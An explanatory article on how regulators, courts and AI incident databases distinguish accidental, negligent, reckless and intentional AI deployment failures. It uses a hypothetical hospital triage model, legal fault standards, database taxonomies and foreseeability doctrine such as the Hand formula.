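# How AI incident investigations tell negligent from deliberate deployment failures

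## Degrees of fault and who decides them

An AI incident investigation is an inquiry into harm that an AI system caused in real use, such as a driverless car's crash or a death after bad advice from a chatbot. Regulators, courts and the editors of public incident databases all carry out such inquiries. They try to establish what went wrong, and often they must also judge how much blame the organisation behind the system deserves, from none to criminal liability.

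Lawyers graded blame long before AI existed, and their scale is the natural one to borrow. The most exact statements of it are in two American texts from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. A volume of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (American Law Institute, 2010) summarises the rules on physical and emotional harm in tort law, the part of civil law under which an injured person sues for money. The *Model Penal Code* is a template that many US states have drawn on for their criminal statutes. Neither text binds a court unless a legislature or a court adopts it, and other countries define the degrees of fault slightly differently.

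When an AI system causes harm, two organisations are commonly involved. The *developer* built or supplied the system, and the *deployer* put it to use in the setting where the harm happened. A *deployment failure* is harm that results from a decision to release the system, configure it or keep it running. Either organisation may have made that decision.

### Four findings about one launch

A hypothetical hospital installs a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The model misses heart attacks in patients over 80, and some of these patients die in the waiting room. These facts stay the same in everything that follows, and only the hospital's records change.

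Suppose first that the hospital had tested the model on past patients, many of them over 80, that the model had done well, and that nobody had reported such a failure before. An investigator would probably call this an unforeseeable accident. The Restatement sections on fault do not define that term, so the investigator reaches this finding by looking for negligence and finding none. The test for negligence is in section 3, which is reprinted in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, a chapter in an open casebook for law students. Under that section, a person who "does not exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances" is negligent. The main factors are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of the precautions that would have reduced it. The hospital had taken the obvious precaution here by testing the model on elderly patients.

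A harm is *foreseeable* if a reasonable organisation in the hospital's position would have anticipated it. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects AI developers to stretch the accident category by calling any novel failure unforeseeable. The paper uses a similar invented case, in which an AI agent moves a cardiac patient down a hospital's surgery list.

If the records instead showed that researchers had published this failure a year before the launch and the hospital never tested for it, the hospital could still be negligent even if nobody on its staff had read the paper. *Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk, whether or not anyone noticed the risk. The section 3 factors weigh heavily against the hospital, because death is the most severe harm and a test on stored records is cheap. A prosecutor would need to prove more. Section 2.02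 of the Model Penal Code also treats a negligent person as one who should have been aware of a risk, but the risk must be substantial and unjustifiable, and the failure to perceive it must be a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, which much ordinary carelessness is not.

In a worse case, the records show that the hospital ran the test, which revealed the missed heart attacks, and that managers read the result and launched the model anyway. This looks like *recklessness*, which means going ahead despite knowing of a serious and unjustified risk. *The Wreckage of Recklessness* (Rapp, 2008) quotes a 2005 draft of Section 2 of the Restatement, which sets two requirements. The person must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone else in the same situation, and the precaution must be so small a burden relative to the risk that skipping it shows indifference. The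 Model Penal Code has a stricter mental element, requiring that the person consciously disregard the risk.

A bad test result alone meets neither definition. If the model missed heart attacks in a few patients over 80 but caught far more overall than the nurses it replaced, the launch might have been defensible, though one would still ask why the hospital did not send everyone over 80 to a nurse. Rapp describes a Massachusetts case, *Sandler v. Commonwealth*, in which a cyclist hit an uncovered drain hole and was thrown from her bicycle. The state had known of the danger and done nothing. The court still found no recklessness because it did not think the likely harm was grave enough. Rapp considers that conclusion questionable, given how many cyclists die of head injuries.

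Rapp also doubts that people can disregard a risk as consciously as the definitions require. More than 250 studies have found that people tend to believe bad events are less likely to happen to them than to others. A manager could read the failed test and sincerely believe that the nurses would catch the errors. Rapp would rather leave recklessness undefined and trust the moral intuition of juries, but that seems unsuitable for an investigator who has to justify a finding in writing.

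In the last set of records, the model gives each patient a score and the hospital chooses the cutoff for admission. According to a memo explaining the choice, a higher cutoff will reduce admissions, and cardiac patients over 80 will fall below it. Nobody at the hospital wants these patients to die, but that may not matter, because *intent* under section 1 of the Restatement covers both acting with the purpose of producing a consequence and acting "knowing that the consequence is substantially certain to result" (as reprinted in CALI's *Intent*, a chapter of another open casebook). *§ 10.04 Frequently Used Mens Rea Terms*, a section of a criminal-law textbook, gives the example of a man who sets off a bomb to kill his wife and prays that the other people will live. Under the ordinary common-law definition, a jury could readily find that he intended their deaths as well.

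Tort law counts both purpose and substantial certainty as intent, but the Model Penal Code separates them. Under the Code, "intentionally" means purposely, and a person who is only aware that a result is practically certain acts *knowingly*. The same memo could therefore support a finding of intent in a civil suit and a finding of knowledge, one step down, in a prosecution. Even the civil finding is open to argument, because no particular patient's death was certain, although the missed diagnoses were. The Restatement's commentary would limit the substantial-certainty test to harm to a particular victim or to a small class of people in one locality, and elderly heart patients at one hospital may or may not be such a class. The Supreme Court of Texas has remarked that the test "has proven difficult to apply". A careful lawyer for the families would also plead recklessness. Prosecutors have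 the same fallback, since under the Code proof of knowledge also satisfies any charge that requires only recklessness or negligence.

### What "deliberate" can mean

In every version, the hospital launched the model on purpose. Calling the episode a deliberate failure could mean only that, or it could mean that the hospital accepted a danger it knew about, or that it intended to harm patients.

Juries can also be unsure whether the act or the harm must be intended. In *Villa v. Derouen*, a 1993 Louisiana appeal reprinted in the CALI chapter, Michael Derouen sprayed gas from a cutting torch at a fellow worker's groin as horseplay, and the gas ignited. He meant to spray the gas but not to burn anyone. The jurors sent the judge a note asking, in effect, whether the law was concerned with the act or the resulting harm. The judge offered only to reread the instruction, and they found for Derouen.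 The appeal court reversed the verdict because battery requires an intention to make contact but not an intention to injure. It ordered Derouen and an insurer to pay $174,307.

Similarly, *Recklessness* (2022), a Massachusetts civil jury instruction, requires that the defendant intended the conduct, whether or not they also intended the harm. For AI systems, a more exact term than "deliberate" is *knowing deployment*, which means releasing a system, or continuing to run it, while aware of the serious risk that later caused harm. This includes the hospital that ignored its own test and the hospital that set its cutoff to reduce admissions, but not the hospital that never tested, however negligent it was.

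### Whose knowledge counts

Whether a deployment was knowing depends on *actual knowledge*, which is what identified people in the organisation knew. *Constructive knowledge* is what the law treats an organisation as knowing because it should have found out. A published paper that nobody at the hospital read can give the hospital only constructive knowledge. *Notice* is information that reached an organisation and should have alerted it to a risk. The hospital would have had notice if the researchers had emailed the paper to its safety office, and it would then be harder to believe that nobody there knew of the risk.

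How much this distinction matters depends on where the case is heard. Under the Massachusetts instruction, a defendant can be reckless without actual knowledge if the risk of grave injury or death must have been obvious to a reasonable company, so even the untested launch might be reckless if the failure was well enough known. California's instruction for elder-abuse cases, in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3113. "Recklessness" Explained* (2025), requires the defendant to have known that harm was highly probable. A paper the company never read could therefore count towards recklessness in Massachusetts but not under the California instruction.

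Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. A manager who strongly suspected that the test had gone badly, and left the report unopened for that reason, could therefore count as knowing that it had.

Fault is harder to determine for an organisation than for an individual because its members may know different things. An engineer may know about the failed test while the executives who approve the launch do not. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes two doctrines that courts have used to attribute fault to companies. One holds a company responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs. The other attributes the intent of senior officials to the company, so the engineer's knowledge may not be enough.

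An investigation can also reach different findings for the developer and the deployer. If the company that built the triage model had seen it miss heart attacks and released it without saying so, that was a knowing deployment, while the hospital, which tested carefully and found nothing, had an accident. The deployer can also be at fault when the developer is not. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines a university that negligently retrains a developer's general-purpose model to diagnose rare diseases. If this leads to a wrong diagnosis, the university may be liable to the patient, but Ramakrishnan finds it hard to believe that any court would also hold the developer liable, unless the developer had reason to suspect the university of carelessness. Similarly, a model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group,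 treats developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, as manufacturers unless a third party has substantially altered the model.

None of these organisations can pass the blame to the software. An AI system is not a legal person, as Mukherjee and Chang point out, so nobody can sue it, and any fault must lie with the people who built, modified, deployed or used it. California also bars defendants in civil cases from using the AI's autonomy as a defence.

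### Who decides, and how sure they must be

All this assumes that the investigator can see the hospital's records, and many cannot. Powers vary by country and by statute, but the usual pattern is this:

| Who judges | What they can compel | Standard of proof | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident database | Nothing; editors rely on news reports, public filings and submissions | No legal standard, only editorial rules | A public entry with no legal force |
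| Regulator | Documents, data and answers within its legal remit, sometimes inspections | Often the balance of probabilities for a penalty, less to open an inquiry | Orders, fines, recalls, loss of a permit |
| Civil court | Relevant documents from both sides and testimony under oath | Balance of probabilities, with a higher standard for some claims | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages |
| Criminal court | Evidence under subpoenas and search warrants, though an accused person may stay silent | Beyond reasonable doubt | Conviction, with a fine or prison |

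Under the *balance of probabilities*, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence, a claim must be more likely true than not. The Massachusetts instruction applies this standard even to recklessness. *Clear and convincing evidence* is a higher standard. In California, a plaintiff must meet it to win *punitive damages*, money awarded beyond compensation to punish conduct worse than negligence. If the conduct was reckless, the plaintiff must prove "despicable" behaviour in conscious disregard of other people's safety, according to the law firm Shouse Law Group.

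Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. A model charge from the New Jersey Courts applies this standard to the offence of recklessly creating a risk of widespread injury, which includes serious injury to five or more people. A related charge from the same courts, *Knowingly or Recklessly Failing to Take Reasonable Measures to Prevent or Mitigate* widespread injury, more closely fits an organisation that leaves a faulty system running. One event can lead to both a criminal and a civil case. In an example from CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*, a driver who causes serious harm may be guilty of a crime and also liable to the victim for negligence.

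Suppose the only evidence that the hospital's managers saw the failed test is a former employee's word, and the managers deny seeing it. A civil jury that finds the employee slightly more believable can find the hospital reckless and award compensation. In California the same jury should refuse punitive damages, and a criminal jury with the same doubts should acquit. A database editor who wrote the entry from newspaper reports in the week of the deaths would not have known about the test, and may have recorded an accident. Both juries and the editor could have done their jobs properly. An acquittal is therefore weak evidence that the hospital was careful, and a database entry that doesn't mention intent is even weaker evidence of this.

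Scholars disagree about how often anyone will be able to prove fault. Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, wrote in June 2026 that many tort scholars thought negligence would ordinarily be infeasible to prove because AI decisions are opaque. Ramakrishnan is more hopeful, arguing that an egregious malfunction supports a strong inference that the developer either skipped a precaution that would have detected the risk or released the model knowing about it. Judges, on this view, should let a jury find negligence from the malfunction alone. That would spare injured people much of the cost of proof, but it would not establish whether the developer had been careless or had known of the risk. Both scholars are involved in the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project begun in October 2024 to draw up principles for such cases.

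### Liability without fault

Under *strict liability* a defendant pays for harm even if it took every reasonable care. The rule applies mainly to defective products and to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Whether it covers AI is unsettled. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, and that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. The Future of Life Institute's bill would classify frontier models as products. If a court treated the triage model as a defective product, the families could recover from its developer even if no record showed fault. The developer would owe only compensation if it had tested carefully and found nothing, but it might also owe punitive damages if it had seen the missed heart attacks before release.

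## How AI incident databases record intent

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms and near-harms that involve AI systems. It opened in November 2020 and held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025). Its editors work from public sources, mostly news stories.

### From a news story to a record

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), published on 1 October, describes the current procedure for adding an incident. Suppose a local newspaper reports the deaths in the hypothetical hospital's waiting room. An editor first stores the article as a *report*, with its full text, author and publication date. The editor then checks that there was a specific event, that an AI system helped to cause it, that it did harm or nearly did, and that at least one source supports all this.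 If the event is new to the database, the editor writes an *incident record* with a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and the names of the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved.

None of these fields records fault. The database accepts documented harm "whether accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced", and the editor does not have to say which kind it was. The test of causation is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This does not depend on fault either, so the answer for the triage model is the same whether the hospital tested it carefully or ignored a failed test.

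The guide also has rules to keep judgments of fault out of the wording. Descriptions should usually leave out the editor's interpretation of intent, and they should not contain moral judgment or speculation about motives. The wording of a title depends on how strong the source is. Editors write "allegedly" while a lawsuit is pending, and state a violation directly only after a court or regulator has formally found one. If the defendant settles without admitting anything, the wrongdoing stays "alleged". A hospital that paid the families in such a settlement the day after its failed test came to light would still have "alleged" in its entry, so the word in an old record is a poor guide to how strong the evidence was.

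Evidence of what managers knew often appears long after an incident. If a court filing revealed the failed test two years later, an editor would attach the filing to the existing incident as another report. But Atherton and McGregor tell editors to rewrite a description only when new information changes the essential event, the harm or the AI's part in it, and the managers' knowledge changes none of these. The editor can add a note about the filing, but this is optional. Someone who reads only the description could easily miss the most important fact about the hospital's fault.

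This restraint is reasonable because the editors cannot question anyone. According to the guide, the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". Any judgment about intent has to come from researchers who later label the records using a *taxonomy*, or fixed set of categories.

### CSET's "probable level of intent"

The most direct attempt came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. An early version of its taxonomy, which survives as the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, has a field called "probable level of intent". Two annotators labelled each incident independently, and colleagues reviewed their work. They had three options:

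- "Accident" means that the harm arose from the system acting in an unexpected way.
- "Deliberate or expected" means that the system's behaviour was roughly what somebody responsible for it, whether a person or an organisation, had expected.
- "Unclear" means that the evidence was contradictory or too thin for either label.

Annotators could label an incident as an accident, or as deliberate or expected, only if the facts were established or highly likely. They labeled 72 incidents as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear.

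The intent field has no category for negligence, so the 72 of these 100 incidents labelled accidents may include some that were somebody's fault. The definitions depend on whether the system's behaviour surprised the people responsible for it, not on whether they took reasonable care. An annotator with full access to the hospital's files would correctly label the carefully tested model's failure an accident. But the hospital that never tested its model and never read the published warning would get the same label, because nobody there expected the missed heart attacks.

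The hospital that launched its model after a failed test is harder to label. Its managers had seen the model miss heart attacks in patients over 80, so further misses were arguably expected. But if the model had missed one in fifty during the test and one in five after launch, the managers would have known about the defect and still have been surprised by how often it occurred. An annotator could then reasonably choose "accident" for what a court might call recklessness. Only the hospital with the memo about its cutoff clearly belongs under "deliberate or expected".

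The field can also make unintentional harm look deliberate. Hoffmann describes a scheduling system that Starbucks used to match staff to predicted customer numbers. It worked as designed and left employees with unstable hours and incomes. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that Starbucks meant to cause hardship and classes the harm as unintentional. Under the early CSET definition, the same facts point to "deliberate or expected", because the system did what its owner expected.

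Each incident also gets only one label, even when several organisations were involved. If the developer of the triage model had hidden the defect from a careful hospital, the developer's expectation alone would be enough to label the incident "deliberate or expected", and the label would not show whose expectation it was.

CSET later revised its taxonomy. The fields in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* include the sector, the system's autonomy and whether the event happened during a test, but not intent. In 2025, Hoffmann, who works at CSET, proposed a simpler division between intentional and unintentional harm. Intentional harm covers systems designed to harm, misuse by users, and attacks on AI systems. Unintentional harm covers malfunctions and bias, failures of human oversight, and side effects of using a working system in the wrong setting.

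Hoffmann concedes that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm" in the middle. Placing a case on that spectrum requires knowing how the developer and deployer made their decisions, which outsiders generally don't. Hoffmann therefore treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. That is a fair rule for a study of how harm happens, but it means that the "unintentional" category includes organisations whose internal records nobody has seen, along with those that have a good excuse.

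A failure classed as unintentional may still be one that people had complained about, as one of Hoffmann's own examples shows. Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled people received. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of recipients. People kept complaining, yet neither the state agency nor the software's supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code. Hoffmann classes the case as an AI failure, which is an unintentional category, and nothing suggests that anyone wanted the errors. But the complaints were notice in the legal sense, and a court could well ask why nobody had acted on them.

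### MIT's labels and the model that assigns them

The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has a causal taxonomy with three fields. *Entity* is the main cause of the risk, whether a human, an AI or something else. *Timing* is whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines *intent* as whether the risk is presented as "an expected or unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal". The page lists 560 incidents as unintentional (57%), 416 as intentional (42%) and 12 as neither. In MIT's own tracker, which has newer figures, the intentional share is about half.

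That is far from CSET's 4 in 100, probably mainly because MIT's field counts anyone's intent, including a criminal's. The most common purpose of the AI systems in the tracker is making deepfake videos. The database lists 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse. If nearly all of those are intentional, they make up about two-thirds of the intentional total. When a fraudster clones a voice to rob someone's parents, "intentional" correctly describes the fraudster's act, but an investigator can't tell from that label whether the company that sold the cloning software had ignored warnings.

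The entity field only partly solves this. Only 281 incidents have a human as the main cause and 8 have "other", so at least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents have the AI as the main cause. In many of these, whoever built or used the system presumably had the intent, but the labels do not identify that person or organisation.

MIT's definition is also unclear in cases of recklessness. The hospital with the memo wanted fewer admissions and expected the missed diagnoses that would follow, which makes the harm intentional. The hospital that ignored its failed test wanted faster triage and knew that some patients would suffer for it. Their deaths fit MIT's wording for intentional, "an expected outcome of pursuing a goal", but also its wording for unintentional, an unintended consequence. Part of the difficulty is that the taxonomy was designed to classify risks, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues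 (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. They ask how far such categories can suit events that have already happened.

A language model applies the labels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version of the tool, which made two requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for each incident. In the first, the model summarised the reports, listed the harms and chose the causal labels, including intent. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm, using only a structured list of the harms. Mylius had found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong classifications.

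The intent label had no such protection, because the model's input included the commentary when it chose the label. An angry article about a careless company might therefore push the label towards "intentional", though Mylius does not report a test of this. In spot checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, but that figure does not cover intent. The tool stores a short justification for each choice, which a researcher can use to check any label that matters.

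The company Arcola AI now builds and runs the classifier. According to MIT, the classifier's labels match the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' labels match each other. That may not be very reassuring for intent, because two careful experts could easily disagree about the hospital with the failed test. MIT advises treating the patterns as indicative. Its tracker also lists possible causes for each incident, but the model generates these, and they are not evidence of what anyone at the company involved knew.

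### Technical causes and the OECD's form

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents a third taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures, which records what a system was for, how it worked and which technical fault caused the harm. "Goals" here means the system's purpose, which could be mistaken for the intent of the people who deployed it. Because press reports seldom explain the technology, annotators infer the likely cause from similar incidents and expert knowledge. They mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it, or "potential" if they are only fairly confident. In the first 41 incidents, 49% of the labels were "known" and 51% were "potential".

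"Known" here describes the annotator's confidence, not the organisation's knowledge. An annotator might suspect that the triage model was trained on too few elderly patients and record a "potential" distributional bias. If the hospital later published training data that confirmed this, the label could change to "known", even if nobody at the hospital had suspected the problem before the deaths. A researcher therefore can't identify reckless companies by searching for "known" failures.

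The taxonomy is also of little use for the hospital with the memo, whose model applied the cutoff exactly as set. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that a taxonomy of technical failures does not fit the many harms in the database that involve no technical failing, such as malicious deepfakes.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has proposed an incident reporting form that governments everywhere could use. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which sets out the proposal, selects 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, from 88 found in four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database. It keeps criteria that appeared in at least three of the schemes or added an essential detail, a method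 that favours information databases already collect.

Sidhu and colleagues note that the form's questions about cause include categories for intentional misuse, human error and overreliance on the system. However, "misuse" suggests using a system for a harmful purpose, which doesn't describe a hospital that launched a triage model despite a bad test result but used it for its intended purpose.

The criteria give less prominence to what an organisation knew before the harm. They fall under eight headings, such as harm details, economic context and the AI model. None is devoted to this knowledge, although the last heading, for other information, leaves room for it. The omission makes sense because anyone may fill in the form, and a patient's daughter, for example, cannot say which test results a hospital's managers had read. Perset and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to put further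 questions to "specific actors with privileged access", which would include the hospital.

### What companies say afterwards

Companies could supply the missing information themselves. In 2023 the database's editors began tagging official responses, hoping that developers and deployers would explain what had gone wrong. For *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined a copy of the database from March 2025, which contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Editors had tagged 163 reports, across 48 incidents, as responses. The database defines a response as a public, official response from an organisation allegedly responsible, and only five of the 163 met that definition.

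Most of the others were reactions from victims, parents or legislators, or remarks that journalists had obtained from a spokesperson. Some of these remarks bear on fault because they show how a company plans to defend itself. One concerned a hospital algorithm that predicted sepsis and made far more errors than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson said customers had been able to tailor the model, which shifts the blame to the deployer. The five official responses were less useful because they promised improvement without saying what the companies had learned or would do differently.

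Richards and colleagues also found that incidents with an identifiable culprit did not lead to more accountability. A single organisation was both developer and deployer in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with tagged responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of incidents with tagged responses.

These percentages are based on only about 16 and 14 incidents. Most of the tagged responses were public reactions, so the comparison is a better measure of where people protested than of who answered for the harm. It is decent evidence that naming a company in a database does not make the company explain itself, but much weaker evidence that anonymity leads to more accountability.

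The researchers tentatively suggest that how companies respond depends more on power than on visibility. Large technology companies engaged seriously when a regulator had authority over the harm, or when the victim was another organisation. Microsoft wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages to the public in its first 24 hours, but it opened an investigation within a month when one of its products harmed an organisation.

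### A dated record as proof of public notice

Several critics have argued that press reports contain too little technical detail for developers to learn from, and Richards and colleagues agree. This lack of detail is an even bigger problem for judging intent. A journalist can often establish that a model failed, but seldom sees the report in which testers predicted the failure or the email in which a manager dismissed their warning.

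Paeth and colleagues add that some facts are impossible to recover. A company may never have kept adequate logs of its system's inputs and outputs, or somebody may have destroyed them. Compulsory reporting would reveal existing documents, but it could not replace missing logs.

A database is much better evidence of what the public could have known than of what a developer intended. A newspaper article may be wrong about why a system failed and still prove that someone had publicly reported the failure by that date. Richards and colleagues quote press coverage of a Tesla that hit a parked police car while on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The journalist noted that this was the third reported collision of its kind with an emergency vehicle. That coverage cannot show what Tesla's engineers believed, but once it was published, it would be hard to argue that nobody outside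 the company had noticed a pattern.

The date that matters for notice is the publication date of the earliest attached report, which editors must copy from the source. The date at the head of an incident is normally the day of the harm, which may be months or years before the public heard of it, and editors may have created the record long after the first article appeared. Atherton and McGregor also warn against hindsight bias, by which they mean treating a later recall or verdict as though the risk had been obvious on the day of the incident. They tell editors to record separately what was known at each stage.

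The database can also record a risk that has not yet led to a harmful event, as an *issue*. Paeth and colleagues describe issues as often being "incidents waiting to happen". The paper that revealed the triage model's weakness a year before the launch would probably qualify. An investigator could then compare the paper's date with the launch date and ask why the hospital had not run a simple test in that year.

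Like the paper that nobody at the hospital read, a public record normally supports only constructive knowledge, meaning that the organisation should have known about the risk. Developers also often change a system substantially and keep the brand, so a failure in the 2022 version might be weak evidence of the risk in 2026. An empty search result is even weaker evidence, because coverage favours rich countries, famous companies and stories in English. A triage model could have failed in a dozen small hospitals without appearing in the database.

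## How courts decide whether a harm was foreseeable

A record of an earlier failure does not settle whether a later one was foreseeable, because no two failures are exactly alike. The hypothetical hospital's lawyers could admit that researchers had warned of missed heart attacks in patients over 80 and still argue that nobody could have predicted these particular deaths. Whether that argument succeeds depends largely on how precisely the court describes the harm, a question that can come up three times in an American negligence case.

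### Duty, breach and proximate cause

To win a negligence case, an injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their injury, and that the breach and the injury are linked closely enough to justify liability. Lawyers call this last requirement *proximate cause*. Abungu explains that American courts consider foreseeability when they decide on duty, breach and proximate cause.

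The judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.*, a New York case from 1928, a railway guard dislodged a package of fireworks, which fell and exploded, injuring Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some way off. Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the majority that the railway owed Palsgraf no duty, because nobody could have predicted that the guard's act would endanger a person standing there. William Andrews, dissenting, wrote that everyone owes a duty of care to everyone else, and that a jury should decide how far liability reaches under proximate cause.

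American states still disagree about whether courts should consider foreseeability at the duty stage. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have stopped doing so, partly because foreseeability depends on facts that a jury should weigh, and courts in New Mexico and Kentucky have since stopped too. Most states still consider it at that stage, but in different ways. Oregon's courts in effect presume that the harm was foreseeable. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska start from the same presumption but let strong reasons of public policy defeat it. New York's judges examine the particular facts. The developer of the triage model might therefore win without a trial in New York on facts that an Oregon judge would send to a jury.

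Even a foreseeable injury does not always create a duty of care. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law protects people against purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or a chatbot causes a child severe distress by talking to them sexually, the developer may owe no duty under existing law, even if the harm was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan wants judges to recognise a duty to take care that AI agents do not do anything that would be a tort or crime if a person did it.

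The jury normally decides whether there was a breach by asking whether the defendant acted as a reasonable person would have, given what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. The jury considers the full range of harm the conduct risked. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi about two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. They owe very different damages, but they were equally negligent because they took the same risks.

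Juries also usually decide proximate cause, by asking whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk that made the conduct careless. A claim can fail this test because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was too unexpected. But courts sometimes interpret foreseeability broadly. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

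An investigator who relies on a judgment should therefore check which of these questions the court answered. If a judge rules that a developer owed no duty because the injury was unforeseeable, the case ends before anyone examines how carefully the developer tested its system, so the ruling is poor evidence that the developer took care.

### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to make breach precise comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of the precaution (*B*) with the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Under the *Hand formula*, a defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if:

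*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose testing the triage model on elderly patients' stored records would have cost $40,000, and a court values a death at $10 million. The test would have been worth its cost if it removed a risk of death greater than 1 in 250. These dollar figures and the probabilities below are invented.

| Description of the harm | *P* | *P* × *L* | Result when *B* is $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
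| A patient dies after a missed case | 1 in 100 | $100,000 | Negligent to skip the test |
| A patient dies through this exact chain of errors | 1 in 5,000 | $2,000 | Not negligent |

Almost any accident becomes improbable if someone describes it in enough detail, for example by saying that the model misread a list of medicines, one nurse was called away, and another trusted the model's score. A defendant who could choose the description would therefore nearly always win. Plaintiffs can cheat by describing the accident too broadly, as "the software makes a mistake". That is close to certain to happen, but most software mistakes hurt nobody, so it would be wrong to multiply its probability by $10 million.

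The description of the harm should cover everything that the skipped precaution would have prevented, which is also how juries are supposed to treat the two drunk drivers. A test on elderly patients' records would have revealed the missed heart attacks whatever the nurses did afterwards. If a missed case can lead to a death through 50 different chains of errors, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000, their combined probability is about 1 in 100. The hospital's $2,000 figure counts only one of those chains, so the hospital is comparing the whole cost of the test with a fiftieth of its benefit.

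A narrow description can still be fair if the precaution is equally narrow. Suppose the families' only complaint was that the hospital had not spent $40,000 on a pharmacist to check medication lists at night, and suppose the pharmacist would have prevented only that one chain of events. The benefit would then be $2,000, and the hospital would not have been negligent for not hiring the pharmacist.

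Few precautions remove a risk entirely. If the test led to a repair that prevented half the deaths, its benefit would fall to $50,000, which still exceeds its cost. If the repair prevented only a third, the benefit would be about $33,000, less than the test's cost, and the hospital would win. Nobody has such exact figures before a launch, and juries weigh the risks and costs more loosely. The formula is most useful for identifying what the two sides disagree about.

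A court may find a developer negligent for not running such a test even if nobody else in the industry runs one. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Few other tugboats had one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost without one. Common practice is much more useful to the plaintiff. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024).

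Some scholars think the formula requires too little care from people who endanger others. The law professor Gregory Keating, whose work Abungu draws on, argues that avoiding physical injury takes priority over providing benefits, so people should sometimes take precautions that cost more than the losses they expect to prevent. On that view, the hospital might have owed its patients the $40,000 test even if it would have removed a risk of only 1 in 400.

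### How broadly to describe an AI failure

In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. It is easy to predict that a chatbot will sometimes invent a case, even though nobody could have predicted that it would invent *Varghese*. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawyers in the early cases often claimed not to know that AI could fabricate information. Since 2024, the American Bar Association and several state bars have told lawyers to understand the limits of these tools before using them, which makes that excuse much harder to believe.

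Restrepo and colleagues also argue from a mathematical model of one component of a language model, in which the output switches from sound legal reasoning to fabrication at a step they can calculate. They conclude that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk. But their model has only four types of content, to which they assigned simple numerical values, and they acknowledge that they deliberately simplified it. It is weak evidence that anyone can predict when a real chatbot will fabricate a case. A court only needs to find that some fabrication was foreseeable, and the published incidents and the bar associations' warnings are much better evidence of that.

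Foreseeability is harder to judge for AI agents because their failures may have no precedent. Yavar Bathaee, one of the scholars Abungu answers, asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do if its builders cannot. Others argue that a system which learns and adapts by itself breaks the link between any human decision and the harm.

Abungu replies that developers chose to build systems that nobody can predict. Engineers always decide which parts of a problem to leave out. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, specifies water and beans as inputs without considering where they come from. Similarly, developers choose complex neural networks over simple decision trees because the networks are more accurate, and give up the ability to explain the results. When they train a system by rewarding it for success, they give up direct control over how it succeeds. Abungu argues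 that it would be unfair to let them use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

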